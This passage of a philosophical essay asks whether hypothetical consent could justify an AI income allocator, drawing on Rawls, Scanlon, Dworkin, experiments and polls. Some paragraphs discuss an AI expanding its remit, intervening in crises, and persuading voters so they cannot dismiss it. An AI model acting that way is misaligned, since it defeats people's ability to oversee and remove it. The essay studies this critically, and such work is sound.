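Two cases from the philosopher Frances Kamm suggest what this leaves out. A city might let ambulances speed if doing so saves five patients for every pedestrian killed. It might also forbid drivers to brake for a pedestrian in the road whenever the delay would kill the five patients on board. Many people accept the speeding policy and reject the ban on braking, even though both save five people for each one killed. A permanent allocator is like the ban on braking, because nobody may stop it even once its victims are in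 plain view. It is worse in one respect, because refusing to brake saves the five patients, whereas leaving a failed allocator in charge saves nobody.

### Living at the allocator's mercy

Scanlon's test lets people object to how a principle treats them, as well as to how much it burdens them. Suppose a lawn survives if only a tenth of the population walks on it, and a rule gives that privilege to one racial group. People outside that group can object even if they would rather nobody walked on the grass.

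Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, makes a complaint of this kind about benevolent AI in *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023). He draws on Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom, on which one agent dominates another if it can interfere in her choices without having to take her interests into account, even if it never does. A dog with a kind owner and the run of the house is still a pet, and Sparrow thinks people under a superintelligent AI would be in the same position and would spend their lives trying to please it in case it turned against them.

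Sparrow argues that even if a properly designed AI would never want to harm anyone, people would still depend on what it wants as long as it could harm them if it wanted to. He thinks only an AI that was unable to act against human interests would leave people free, but he doubts that anyone could build such limits into a superintelligence. He also warns that fixing its goals would be dangerous if it had misunderstood those interests.

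Sparrow's standard for governments is easier to meet. A government's power is compatible with freedom if citizens can contest its decisions and, in the last resort, overthrow it. A removable allocator might meet that standard. Sparrow assumes that a superintelligence could defeat any attempt to limit its power, but an allocator that raises the lowest place from 30 to 60 might not need to be nearly that capable.

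Rost is less optimistic about dismissal. His test case is a superintelligent system with a limited remit, a human override and regular reauthorization, and he assumes it is at least trying to do its job. He still finds domination, because a formal right to override the system is no use to people who can't exercise it in practice. Legislators can see whether a central bank has met its inflation target and can change its mandate if it hasn't. But they might not be able to tell whether a much more capable system had caused a housing shortage or prevented a worse one.

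Rost also describes how such a system could expand beyond its remit with everyone's approval. Legislatures could give it more tasks because it does them well, or it could step in during a crisis and have them ratify the intervention afterwards. After twenty years without trouble, a finance minister may well see the officials trained to take over from it as a waste of money.

Persuasion is another threat. The online essay *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* argues that democracy would survive superintelligence only if whoever controlled the AI allowed it to. A commenter adds that such a system could steer public opinion without breaking any law. If the allocator can talk voters into keeping it, their vote does little to constrain it.

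However, a market also lets some people dominate others. Sparrow himself says that many women and many employees know what it is like to live at someone else's whim. The cleaner may be afraid to complain to her boss about unpaid overtime, or to her landlord about the damp. A guaranteed income would make her less dependent on them, though more dependent on the allocator. Republicans therefore have to compare the allocator's power, which is large but which people can dismiss, with the many smaller powers of bosses and landlords, which the cleaner can't dismiss.

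### Losing the chance to choose

People also have reason to want what happens to them to depend on their own choices. Scanlon calls this the value of choice, and critics have tested it with an example in which city officials have to move toxic waste, which will release dangerous fumes. If they warn everyone, some people will come to look and damage their lungs. If they move it secretly, fewer people will be hurt, but those people will have had no chance to protect themselves.

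Contractualists say the officials should give the warning. People in general have reason to want control over the risks they face, and reason to object when officials hide information because they think the public can't handle it. By the same reasoning, someone could object to an allocator that secretly steered her into the career that suited her best, even if she would have chosen a worse one herself.

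The seriousness of this complaint depends on the allocator's design. An allocator could set incomes but let people choose their own jobs and spend their own money. The cleaner might then have more real choices at 60 than the market gives her at 30.

The loss of collective choice is harder to fix through design. In *The Perfect Politician*, Lechterman imagines an ideal AI ruler, an "algocrat", that knows what citizens prefer but follows its own judgment about justice and the common good. He argues that two common defenses of democracy are hard to sustain against it. People who value democracy for its results would have to hand over power if the algocrat's results were reliably better. The algocrat also poses a problem for those who value democracy because it treats citizens as equals, since it is not a member of society, has no use for luxuries, and does not set any citizen above the rest.

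Sparrow would not accept the point about equality, because he thinks that being subject to a superior power is bad even if everyone is equally subject to it. Lechterman considers a different reply, that people have an interest in seeing their society as their own work. Under the algocrat they might feel alienated from laws that none of them had made, however good those laws were. He is unsure how much this interest matters, and expects that many people would trade it for a dramatic reduction in injustice.

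In a pairwise comparison, alienation seems too weak a complaint to justify keeping the market. The landlord would have to tell the cleaner that she should stay at 30 so that he can feel at home in his society. Alienation has more force as a reason to choose the removable allocator over the permanent one, since the cleaner would still reach 60 if all went well.

### Reasons that citizens cannot follow

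Rawls holds that those who exercise political power must be able to justify it with reasons that all citizens can assess, an idea known as public reason. Rost distinguishes two ways an AI system might fail to meet this condition. Its reasoning may be opaque, meaning that people lack the tools to inspect it, which better engineering could fix. Or it may be incomprehensible, meaning that people could not follow it even if they saw every step. A 200-page court judgment is difficult but not incomprehensible in this sense, because a patient reader can follow it. Rost thinks a superintelligent system would lose its advantage if it had to stick to reasoning that people can follow.

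This complaint is weaker against an allocator that is less capable or has a narrow job. Tenants might not understand how a system matched 40,000 families to flats, but they could read the criteria and check whether large families were still living in one room. The complaint is much stronger when the system also decides what counts as a fair result.

Even reasons that everyone understands would not settle who should decide, because expertise alone does not give anyone the authority to decide. Rost finds Estlund's distinction between expertise and authority in *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely defendants are to reoffend. The Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult the program when sentencing if they were warned about its limitations. On Rost's reading, a score could inform a sentence but not determine it, and greater accuracy would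 not have changed that.

### A justification with no reasonable objection

In *Reply to Copp, Gaus, Richardson, and Edmundson*, Estlund (2011) holds that we owe each person a justification for political power that is open to no possible objection from any "qualified" (roughly, reasonable) point of view. Every doctrine the justification relies on must meet the same standard.

Reasonable people disagree about what fairness requires, so they will also disagree about how well the allocator judges it. This is a problem for the argument that the allocator should rule because it is the best judge of fairness. An argument that the allocator delivers medicines faster than the ministry is harder to reasonably reject, but it supports only an allocator for medicines.

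The philosopher David Copp prefers a weaker requirement, that every qualified point of view *could* accept the justification. If a reasonable person could either accept or reject a claim, such as the claim that a machine can know what people deserve, it might meet Copp's requirement but would fail Estlund's.

Estlund also denies that unanimous actual consent is enough. People change their minds, and he sees no reason to hold a middle-aged citizen to a justification that she accepted in college. This counts heavily against a permanent allocator, which would bind her for life. If the allocator were removable, she could help remove it, but only if enough other people also changed their minds.

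Someone who rejects Estlund's standard is not making an obvious mistake, since Estlund concedes that he has offered little positive argument for it. He answers objections to it and then explores what sort of theory it would support if it were true. He also concedes that he has said little to defend his claim that democracies tend to make good decisions. His theory relies on that claim, so even he thinks the quality of decisions matters.

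### What the objectors would impose on others

People who reject the allocator have to defend the alternative, which in the example leaves the cleaner at 30. The landlord cannot simply reply that the rents belong to him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that contractualists have to justify property rights too, and that people who miss out will reject a very unequal system. Thomas Nagel suspects that no principle can pass the test as the world now is, because any principle that does enough for the destitute will seem to ask too much of the rich. If he is right, somebody could reasonably reject any alternative to the allocator as well.

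Good decisions may also matter more than who makes them. *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* warns of dictatorship, but also says that we really want good government, and that democracy is merely the best form anyone has tried. A commenter asks why anyone would tie a benevolent superintelligence to fixed rules. We put up with rules that sometimes give bad results largely because we do not trust governments to use their discretion well.

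Rost calls the appeal to results the strongest case for AI rule. He answers that people would still need an independent way to tell whether the results were good, and that a vastly superior system might be the only one able to judge whether their measures were useful. This is a serious problem for judging whether a society has become more just, but less so for checking whether the cleaner can afford to heat her flat.

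Rost also considers the objection that his framework was bound to count against an AI ruler because it comes from democratic theory. He replies that applying it to existing institutions such as central banks yields mixed verdicts. This shows that the framework does not condemn every unelected body, but someone who cares only about results still has no reason to adopt it.

The permanent allocator is fairly easy to reject because people could choose the removable one instead. They would get about 8 points less on average, but the cleaner would still very probably get 60. The permanent allocator carries a 5% risk of a ruined life with no way out, and even if it works, it leaves everyone at its mercy. Sparrow allows that we might in some circumstances have to agree that we should become an AI's pet, but these do not seem to be such circumstances.

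The removable allocator is much harder to reject in favor of the market. An objector would have to show either that dismissal would not work in practice, which is quite possible, or that living under a system people can dismiss is worse than living at 30.

Even if nobody could reasonably reject a removable allocator, the same might be true of other arrangements, such as a market with more generous redistribution. Scanlon expects many different sets of principles to pass his test. Where people need a shared rule and several would do, he thinks convention has to settle which one applies, and people must then respect their society's convention. So a company could be acting wrongly if it replaced an acceptable system that people already had with its own allocator, even if the allocator was also acceptable.

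### Acceptability tests in an AI's instructions

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, tells Claude not to deceive people. It defines deception as trying to create false beliefs that people have not agreed to and would not agree to if they understood what was happening. This test of hypothetical consent only limits what Claude may do, whereas the argument for the allocator uses hypothetical consent to give a system power over people.

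A company could go further and tell an AI system to act only in ways that people with very different outlooks could reasonably accept. This would be a sensible precaution for a system that deals with millions of people, since it would discourage the system from imposing one group's values on everyone else. But an action could pass this test without those people having agreed to anything. The test is also weaker than Scanlon's or Estlund's, because people may be able to accept something they could just as reasonably reject. And if the system applies the test itself, it decides which objections are reasonable. Like Kant's test for laws, the test would also assess the system's decisions, not its right to make them.

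Other instructions in the constitution would matter more to whether people could really dismiss an allocator. Claude is supposed to be wary of promoting its own views and to respect people's right to reach their own conclusions, partly because it talks to so many people at once. An allocator that followed this rule would not campaign to stay in its role. However, Anthropic says that Claude's behavior might not always match the constitution. Anthropic also wrote the document for its general-access models and has other models for specialized uses that do not fully fit it. A system built to run an economy could easily be one of those.

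## Comparing the prediction with what real people choose

The claim that people would agree to an AI allocator is partly a prediction about human behavior. Experimenters can ask people to choose the rules of a small economy before they learn which place in it they will get. This can only approximate Rawls's veil of ignorance, because real people can't forget who they are.

### Choosing a principle for an AI assistant

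*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiments closest to the allocator argument. The team, mostly at DeepMind and including Iason Gabriel, recruited 2,508 people in Britain for five online studies and analyzed responses from the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test.

Each participant joined a group of four tree harvesters, whose fields ranged from sparse to dense, and expected a bonus that grew with the harvest. An AI assistant would collect extra trees for some of the group, and the participant chose whether it would help the players who started out most disadvantaged or collect as many trees as possible, which meant working in the dense fields. Some participants knew which field they had when they chose, and the rest chose behind the veil. The other three harvesters were bots, although in every study except the fourth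 the researchers told participants that the bots were people.

| Study | Recruited | What changed | Odds ratio: choosing to help the worst off | Odds ratio: keeping a choice that no longer pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic version | 9.3 | 8.6 |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 891 | Participants played a real-time game | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the others were bots | 4.5 | No significant difference |
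| 5 | 235 | The principles were just "A" and "B" | No significant difference | No significant difference |

An odds ratio above 1 means that the result was more likely behind the veil. Suppose 75% of the people behind the veil chose to help the worst off. An odds ratio of 9.3 would then mean that about 24% of the comparison group did so, and an odds ratio of 2.6 would mean that about 54% did. The two largest studies therefore suggest a real effect, but a much smaller one than the first study did.

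In *How can we build human values into AI?*, a summary for DeepMind's website, Gabriel and McKee (2023) put the share behind the veil at almost three quarters. They give the comparison group's share inconsistently, as both about half that and almost a quarter. They also write that the pattern held in all five versions of the game, but the veil had no significant effect in the fifth, where participants saw bar charts of the outcomes but no description of the principles in words. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that people may need the words to start thinking morally. If so, whether people "would agree" to an allocator could depend on whether they see a table of payoffs or a promise to help the disadvantaged.

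When asked to explain their choices, people behind the veil mentioned fairness more often in four of the five studies. In the first study, mentioning fairness accounted for about 51% of the variation in what people behind the veil chose, compared with 6.5% for their attitude to risk and at most 2.5% for their politics. This comparison somewhat overstates the role of fairness, because participants were explaining a choice they had just made, while the risk questions were about their attitudes in general. Still, the finding fits poorly with Rawls's argument, in which the parties pursue their own interests and the veil makes the result fair. Many of these participants seem to have reached a similar principle by trying to be fair.

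### Whether the choice lasts

After the harvest, the researchers gave each participant a new field at random and asked which principle they would choose for another round. In the second study, some participants had gained from their first choice but would now lose by it. Among those who had chosen to help the worst off, 66% of the people who chose behind the veil kept that principle, compared with 30% of the people who had known their field. Among those who had chosen the largest total harvest, the figures were 29% and 33%, respectively.

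These figures fit Rawls's view that people can go on endorsing principles they chose behind the veil. But part of the gap could also come from who chose the principle. People who knew they had a sparse field had a selfish reason to choose help for the worst off, which would explain why many of them dropped the principle when they got a better field. The veil may have reduced the share of such people among those who chose the principle, without making anyone more committed to it.

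The extra round was also hypothetical, so participants lost nothing by sticking to a principle. Yet about a third of those who had chosen behind the veil to help the worst off abandoned that principle as soon as it stopped helping them. Someone who must live under an allocator for decades would be far more tempted to abandon it.

### Groups that wanted a floor

Weidinger and colleagues offered only two principles, but Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer had earlier offered four and let people propose others. Their *Choosing Justice* (1992) reports 98 experiments with groups of five students in Canada, the United States and Poland.

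In the basic version, students read about four principles for distributing income: maximize the lowest income, maximize the average, maximize the average with a guaranteed minimum, or maximize the average with a limit on the gap between rich and poor. They took a test on the principles, then practiced by choosing among income tables and drawing a slip that assigned them to an income class. They received a dollar for every $10,000 on the slip. Then the group discussed the principles, typically for about 25 minutes, and voted by secret ballot. If the vote was unanimous, the chosen principle determined which income tables could set their pay. Otherwise, the experimenters picked a table at random.

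Of the 81 groups that chose a principle, 78% chose the highest average with a guaranteed floor. Ten groups chose the highest average without a floor, as Harsanyi would predict, and one chose the highest possible floor, the experimenters' version of Rawls's difference principle. Students wanted to prevent destitution, but they also wanted to reward work and keep a chance of getting rich. The Polish and North American students chose similarly, despite differences in their motives and attitudes.

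They agreed less about how high the floor should be. The average was between about $10,300 and $11,300 a year at the three North American sites, and about $19,700 in Poland. Such disagreements can decide the outcome. In the invented economies, raising the minimum from 20 to 25 switched the choice from the removable allocator to the market.

The result also depends on whether the floor has to hold when the machine fails. The students knew that the experimenters would honor the floor, so only their own place was left to chance. If the floor applies only to what people in the lowest place can expect on average, the permanent allocator passes easily, because that average is 66.5. Frohlich and Oppenheimer quote the philosopher Richard Hare, who compares a floor to fire insurance, which people buy to rule out a calamity. Someone who wants a floor for that reason would hardly accept one that disappears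 in the calamity, but the experiments did not test this.

### Why other experiments favor the greater good

Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good*, found that the veil can also lead people toward Harsanyi's answer. They ran seven experiments with 6,261 participants. In one dilemma, pushing a man off a footbridge would stop a trolley from killing five people. Some participants first considered what they would want if they were equally likely to be any of the six, and they were more likely than others to judge that it was right to push him. The exercise also made people more likely to give real money to the more effective of two charities and to favor self-driving cars that save the most lives.

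*Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias* (Huang, Bernhard and colleagues, 2021) applied the method to rationing ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic. Giving ventilators to younger patients would probably save more years of life, but some people consider this ageist and prefer a rule such as first come, first served. Here too, veil-of-ignorance reasoning can reduce self-serving bias, but it doesn't settle what kind of impartiality people should adopt.

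The results differ partly because participants faced different choices. On the footbridge, the worst outcome is death whatever anyone does, so concern for the worst outcome doesn't favor either option, and the choice depends on how many people die. In the harvesting game, participants weigh one person's larger harvest against another's smaller one, so they can favor the worst off. Huang, Greene and Bazerman also gave people an equal chance of being each person affected, as Harsanyi recommends. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's students could choose a compromise that included a floor, which the harvesting game didn't offer. Some of Weidinger and colleagues' participants might have chosen one too, and the researchers suggest testing such mixed principles.

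People may also judge differently when they could end up in any of the positions themselves than when they are deciding for others. In *Empirical research on ethical preferences*, a review of surveys and experiments, Schokkaert and Tarroux (2021) conclude that people choosing behind a veil have different preferences from people asked to act as a social planner. They also find that people care strongly about the causes of income differences. A veil that hides who worked hard and who inherited a fortune may therefore hide something that people consider relevant to justice.

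The experiments therefore support step 2 of the allocator argument only loosely. People who don't know their place often choose less selfishly, but their choices depend on the options and how the experimenter presents them. A defender could fairly reply that Rawls's parties are idealized, so the mistakes of students and online volunteers don't count against them. But a defender who says this can no longer claim that ordinary people would agree.

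### Language models as imagined contractors

If real people make imperfect contractors, researchers might use AI systems to simulate better ones. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, suggests that a language model could offer a "view from everywhere." Rawls's contractors don't know their own identities, whereas a model has learned from the writing of people with many identities and has no class or family of its own. But Neuman warns that a model that favors the poor may be applying Rawls's principle, maximizing welfare, or just repeating the kind of answer its developers rewarded. He proposes using fictional groups with unfamiliar names to test whether the model responds to who is actually worse off.

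Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, reran Frohlich and Oppenheimer's basic experiment with groups of AI agents. The agents played university students, took turns speaking and received symbolic payoffs. The table shows how many groups chose each principle, with 34 of the original human groups for comparison.

| Groups | Highest floor | Highest average | Average with a floor | Average with a limited gap | No agreement |
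|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 1 | 1 | 23 | 2 | 7 |
| AI agents, main comparison | 0 | 1 | 29 | 0 | 3 |
| Chinese models | 14 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 4 |
| US models | 4 | 2 | 21 | 0 | 6 |
| Agents using English | 0 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 4 |
| Agents using Mandarin | 1 | 0 | 27 | 0 | 6 |
| Agents using Spanish | 0 | 0 | 17 | 2 | 15 |

In the main comparison, the AI groups had the same favorite as the human groups but reached agreement more often. Part of the difference in agreement probably comes from how the experimenters treated the human groups. The seven groups that failed to agree in Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiments were all in Poland, where the experimenters ended the discussion at the first impasse. Among the groups that agreed, 85% of the human groups and 97% of the AI groups chose the floor.

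The other rows are more worrying for anyone who wants to simulate a contract. Fourteen of the 33 groups using Chinese models chose the highest floor, compared with only one human group. Agents using Spanish failed to agree almost half the time. A developer who wanted a particular verdict could try several models and languages and publish the most convenient result. Deck and colleagues call this "translation hacking" and want researchers to document their choices of model and language.

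A model that makes the same choices as people may still not keep agreements as they do. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compares models with people in a game where players repeatedly decide how much of their money to put into a common fund. In the first round, eight of the eleven models fell within a preset margin of human behavior, but by the last round none did. People tend to contribute less as the game goes on, but seven of the models gave more at the end than at the start. Simulated citizens could therefore make an allocator's terms look easier for people to live with than they would be.

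Neuman also objects to the substitution on political grounds. A government that owes people a consultation can't fulfill that duty by using a model to predict what they would say, however accurate the prediction. He also notes that an AI agent with a continuing role in an organization could become an interested party. This would be a particular problem if an allocator simulated the citizens who were supposed to authorize it.

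### Asking people whether they want AI to decide

Pollsters have asked people about AI rule more directly, though without a veil. IE University in Spain put the idea to 2,769 people in 11 countries in a survey published in 2021. According to NBC Washington, the question was whether to reduce the number of national parliamentarians and give their seats to an AI with access to people's data. Pérez-Ortiz's *Will AI replace policymakers?* gives a version in which the AI would use the data "to maximise your interests". If respondents saw those words, they were asked about an AI described as benevolent.

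In Europe as a whole, 51% were in favor. Mobiinside reported the highest support in Spain (66%), followed by Italy (59%) and Estonia (56%). Protothema's *Most Europeans want MPs to be replaced by algorithms, survey shows* (2021) reported majorities against the idea in the UK (69%), the Netherlands (56%) and Germany (54%). About 75% of Chinese respondents supported it, and 60% of Americans opposed it. If the sample was spread evenly, each country had only about 250 respondents and a margin of error of around six points, so the German majority could be due to chance.

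Headlines about replacing politicians also overstate the result, because the question left some human politicians in parliament. The question didn't cover whether voters could later take the seats back from the AI, so the answers don't show whether people would accept a removable allocator, a permanent one or neither.

Another survey question comes closer to economic allocation. IE University's *1 in 2 Europeans want to replace national MPs with robots* reports that a third of Europeans would rather have an algorithm than a civil servant decide their welfare payments or their visa to work abroad. That is well below the 51% who would give an algorithm seats in parliament. Some people may dislike politicians more than they trust algorithms, or may be more careful when the decision affects their own income.

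Two years earlier, a quarter of Europeans had said they would prefer AI to make important decisions about running their country, according to IE University's *One in four Europeans favor Artificial Intelligence making policy decisions over politicians*. The questions and countries differed, so the two results don't show that support doubled. Both polls also predate ChatGPT, and people who have since used AI every day may answer differently.

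### Living under a rule that others chose

Frohlich and Oppenheimer also studied what happens when people have to live under a principle. In 28 of the 98 experiments, students earned money by correcting spelling mistakes in dense passages by the sociologist Talcott Parsons. After each of three rounds, the experimenters taxed the higher earners to help the lowest earners. Eighteen groups chose their principle. The experimenters imposed an income floor on the other ten without discussion, because earlier groups had chosen that principle most often.

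Those ten groups were in roughly the position of citizens under a hypothetical contract. They lived under a rule that similar people had chosen behind a veil, without being asked themselves.

The floor remained the most popular principle whether students had chosen it or not, and those who paid the taxes did not turn against it. Students under an imposed floor were less satisfied at first, but by the end the gap had narrowed and was no longer statistically significant. They remained less confident in their ranking of the principles. Students who had helped choose the principle corrected an average of 5.8 mistakes in the first round and 7.0 in the last. The others' average rose from 5.7 to 6.0, an increase that could easily be chance. Frohlich and Oppenheimer consider whether the discussion had merely created team spirit, but think other factors also contributed.

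This gives some support to defenders of the allocator, since people came to accept a sensible rule that others had imposed on them. But the students accepted a fixed rule about small sums of money in an experiment that would soon end. An allocator would keep making new decisions, some of them about people's homes and jobs. A longer experiment could let an AI system set the taxes and allow some groups to dismiss it. That would be better evidence of whether people are willing to be ruled in this way, but it would not show whether someone who refused to pay would be doing anything wrong, or what would entitle the system to make her pay.

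## Testing whether an imagined agreement binds anyone

Suppose the first two steps of the argument are sound, so that the removable allocator is benevolent and allocates well, and everyone behind a fair veil of ignorance would choose it over the market. Step 3 is the claim that this imagined agreement authorizes the allocator to take income from people who never agreed to anything.

Ronald Dworkin makes the best-known objection to claims of this kind in *The Original Position*, a 1973 essay on Rawls. He grants for the sake of argument that the parties would choose Rawls's two principles, and asks why that should be a reason to apply those principles to real people. A real contract is a reason to hold people to its terms. People usually sign because they expect to benefit, but if one of them has miscalculated, it is still generally fair to hold him to the bargain, because his signature is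 a further reason beyond those that led him to sign. Nobody has signed a hypothetical contract, so Dworkin concludes that "it is no contract at all" rather than a weaker sort of contract.

Stark (2000), in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*, calls this the "standard indictment" because so many philosophers accept it, including some who defend hypothetical contracts for other purposes.

### The poker hand

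In Dworkin's first case, two poker players discover mid-hand that the deck is one card short. One suggests throwing the hand in. The other refuses, because he knows he will win and wants the money in the pot. The first player might reply that the other would certainly have agreed to throw it in if someone had raised the possibility of a short deck before the game.

Dworkin thinks the first player has a point, which is that throwing in the hand is so fair and sensible that only someone with a winning hand would object. This is a point about fairness rather than agreement, so if the second player could show that throwing in the hand was unfair, he would have no other argument to answer.

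The landlord in the invented economies is in a similar position. He has 70 in the market and would have 60 under a working removable allocator. A defender of the allocator may tell him that he would have agreed to it before he knew he would own buildings. On Dworkin's account, this is an indirect way of saying that the allocator is fair and that the landlord objects only because he is doing well. Both claims may be true, but the landlord can dispute them, and the defender then has to argue about fairness.

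That argument would be harder to win than the one about the cards. Few people would insist on playing out a hand from a faulty deck unless they were winning. But people behind the veil choose different economies depending on how they treat risk, and even the cleaner, who expects to gain from the allocator, might object to living at its mercy.

Dworkin then supposes that the second player would have accepted the rule only because he was desperate to play and the other man insisted on it. His hypothetical agreement would not even suggest that the rule is fair. He could admit that he would have agreed and add that he was lucky nobody brought it up. Yet if he had actually agreed for that reason, he could not have escaped the rule by claiming duress. His reason for agreeing therefore determines whether an imagined agreement supports the rule, even though it would not affect whether a real one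 binds him.

A theorist could produce the same result by making the parties choose between a permanent allocator and an economic collapse. They would choose the allocator. The landlord could concede this and reply that he is glad he never faced that choice.

### The painting and the long shot

In the next case, a man owns a painting and on Monday does not know its value. He would have sold it for $100 that day if someone had offered. On Tuesday he discovers that it is valuable. Dworkin says that the man's willingness to accept $100 on Monday would not make it fair for a court to force him to sell at that price on Wednesday.

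On Monday the landlord is behind the veil of ignorance, on Tuesday he learns his place in society, and on Wednesday the allocator enforces its decision. The table uses the same invented figures to show what the market and the removable allocator are worth on each day to him and, for comparison, to the cleaner.

| | Landlord: market | Landlord: allocator | Cleaner: market | Cleaner: allocator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
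| Monday, behind the veil | 50 | 68 | 50 | 68 |
| Tuesday, knowing their places | 70 | 58 | 30 | 58 |
| Wednesday, if the allocator works | 70 | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| Wednesday, if it fails | 70 | 20 | 30 | 20 |

On Monday the landlord expects to gain 18 points from the allocator, but by Tuesday he expects to lose 12. If officials come to collect his rents on Wednesday, they can truthfully say he would have signed on Monday, but he can reply that nobody asked him to sign.

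If the man had actually sold his painting on Monday, the buyer would own it, even if the seller regretted the price. Likewise, if the landlord had actually agreed to the allocator before he knew his place, he could hardly complain about losing 10 points. People often make binding agreements without knowing how things will turn out. Someone who insures her house against fire cannot reclaim the premiums just because it never burned down. But an insurance company cannot bill a man who never bought a policy just because buying one would have been wise.

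The cleaner might object that the comparison with the painting begs the question, because the painting belongs to its owner, whereas the landlord is entitled to his rents only under market rules she never agreed to. This objection is serious and may be right, but it is an argument that the rules of property are unfair, and it doesn't depend on what the landlord would have signed on Monday. Dworkin's point also supports her, since an imagined agreement to the market would not bind her either.

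In a third case, someone holds a betting ticket on a horse that is a long shot. Before the race, he might be wise to sell the ticket for twice what he paid, but that does not make it fair for someone else to take it from him for that sum when the horse is about to win. The owner of the painting did not know a fact that an expert could have told him, whereas nobody knows the result of a race in advance. Dworkin's objection therefore applies to choices made under risk as well as those made without the available facts.

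On Monday the landlord's stake in the market is equally likely to turn out to be worth 30, 50 or 70, so exchanging it for an allocator worth 68 would be a very good trade. By Wednesday the stake has turned out to be worth 70, and the defender wants to take it because the landlord would have accepted the trade on Monday. The landlord would not even get 68 in return, since his place under the allocator is worth only 58 in expectation.

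### Antecedent and actual interest

A defender could give up the contract and argue that the allocator is in everyone's interest. Dworkin agrees that this sort of argument would be sound if its premise were true, but he points out that the premise could refer to either antecedent or actual interest. A gambler's antecedent interest is to bet on the horse with the best odds given what he knows, even if it then loses, while his actual interest is to bet on the winner, even if that bet was silly when he made it.

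The landlord loses 10 points if the allocator works and 50 if it fails, so the allocator is not in everyone's actual interest. The defender must therefore mean antecedent interest, which depends on what people know at the time. The allocator is in the landlord's antecedent interest on Monday and against it on Tuesday. The defender has to explain why the landlord's interest on Monday should determine what happens to him on Wednesday, when he knows much more.

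Dworkin notes that a bet on a horse may be good before the race and bad at the same odds once the horse has stumbled on the first turn. Similarly, people might have been wise to accept a permanent allocator with a 5% chance of failure, but if it fails, the good odds beforehand are no reason to keep them under it. The removable allocator partly avoids this problem because people can act on what they have learned. But the landlord cannot dismiss it unless enough other people want to as well.

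The defender could instead change the terms so that the allocator is in everyone's antecedent interest on Tuesday too. Suppose the removable allocator left everyone in the same rank as before. The lowest person would expect 58 instead of 30, the middle person 68 instead of 50, and the landlord 78 instead of 70. Everyone could know exactly who they were and still expect to gain, so the defender would not need a veil. People who would otherwise have moved up would lose out. Dworkin accepts that principles are fair if the people they govern have actually chosen them, or if they serve those people's common antecedent interest. On these terms, the allocator would have a good claim to be fair.

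An AI allocator would not have the right to rule people just because they all expected to benefit from it. The residents of a block of flats might all expect to gain if the better-run committee across the road took over their building, but that committee would still have no right to bill them.

Lyons (1974), in *The Nature of the Contract Argument*, describes a society that raises a further problem for step 3. Its members have unanimously agreed to live as equals. They realize that some inequality would make them all better off, but they freely and unanimously reject it. Lyons allows that they may be irrational in terms of self-interest, but sees little reason to call them or their institutions unjust.

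A whole society might turn down an AI allocator in the same way, even though everyone in it expected to gain. If hypothetical agreement were enough to authorize an institution, a company could rightly install the allocator after everyone who would live under it had refused, which is very hard to believe. A defender could add that real refusal cancels hypothetical agreement, but then the landlord can cancel his hypothetical agreement by refusing. If the condition applied only when a majority refused, the real vote would decide the matter.

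### Whether the veil only removes unfair advantages

A defender of Rawls can answer that what the landlord knows on Tuesday should not count. The veil exists to stop people from demanding principles that favor their own wealth or talents. If all the landlord has learned since Monday is something he should ignore when choosing principles of justice, his relevant interest has not changed.

Dworkin replies that this confuses Rawls's argument with a different one. Rawls could have given the parties full knowledge of themselves and prohibited obviously unfair principles, such as special privileges for named people. If everyone had still found his two principles in their interest, that would have been a real argument for the principles. But in Rawls's version, ignorance changes what it is in the parties' interest to choose, as well as limiting what they may ask for.

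Suppose the landlord knows his position in society but may not propose rules that name him. He can still prefer the market, because it gives 70 to whoever owns buildings. A contract gives every party a veto, and he would use his. Behind the veil of ignorance he has the same veto but no reason to use it, because everyone has the same information and wants the same things. As Dworkin points out, a contract with only one party would then have the same result.

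Dworkin puts the defender in a dilemma:

- If the principles that people reject behind the veil are obviously unfair, we can reject them for that reason. The veil and the parties' self-interest then play no part in the argument.
- If those principles are not obviously unfair, then making people ignorant so that they will reject them is not just a way of ruling out unfairness.

In the allocator's case, the rejected option is the market. If it is plainly unfair to leave a cleaner at 30 when she could have 60, the defender should tell the landlord that, without appealing to Monday. But if reasonable people can disagree about whether the market is unfair, the defender cannot claim that hiding the landlord's place from him merely stops him from demanding something unfair.

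The veil might avoid this dilemma by excluding bad reasons for choosing a principle, whether or not the principle itself is unfair. We can object to how someone reaches a decision without knowing which decision is right. For example, even before we know which side ought to win a case, we can say that the judge should not know which side would pay her.

However, the defender would then have to show that what the veil hides is like a bribe. This is plausible for inherited wealth, but less plausible for a skill that someone has spent twenty years acquiring or a conviction that no machine should govern human beings, which the veil also hides. The defender would also now be arguing from impartiality rather than from an agreement. Rawls himself answers along these lines when he says that we already accept the conditions of the original position or could come to accept them on reflection.

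Lyons suggests another way a fair procedure can matter. Suppose there is too little medicine in an epidemic to treat everyone, and nobody has a better claim to it. A fair lottery can then decide who gets it, and the result is fair because the lottery is fair. Rawls calls this "pure procedural justice." On Lyons's reading, Rawls thinks that principles of justice are right because people would choose them by a fair procedure, and that there is no other standard for judging them.

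A lottery decides who gets the medicine only if somebody actually runs the lottery. The original position might be different, because the parties all reason alike from the same facts and anyone can try to work out their conclusion. Lyons points out that we can do this only imperfectly, since we can try to be impartial but can't give ourselves full knowledge or perfect rationality.

The larger difficulty for an AI allocator is that its defenders also judge it by its results. They say it would house and feed people better than the market does, so they can no longer say that the procedure alone makes it right.

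### The same objection in economics

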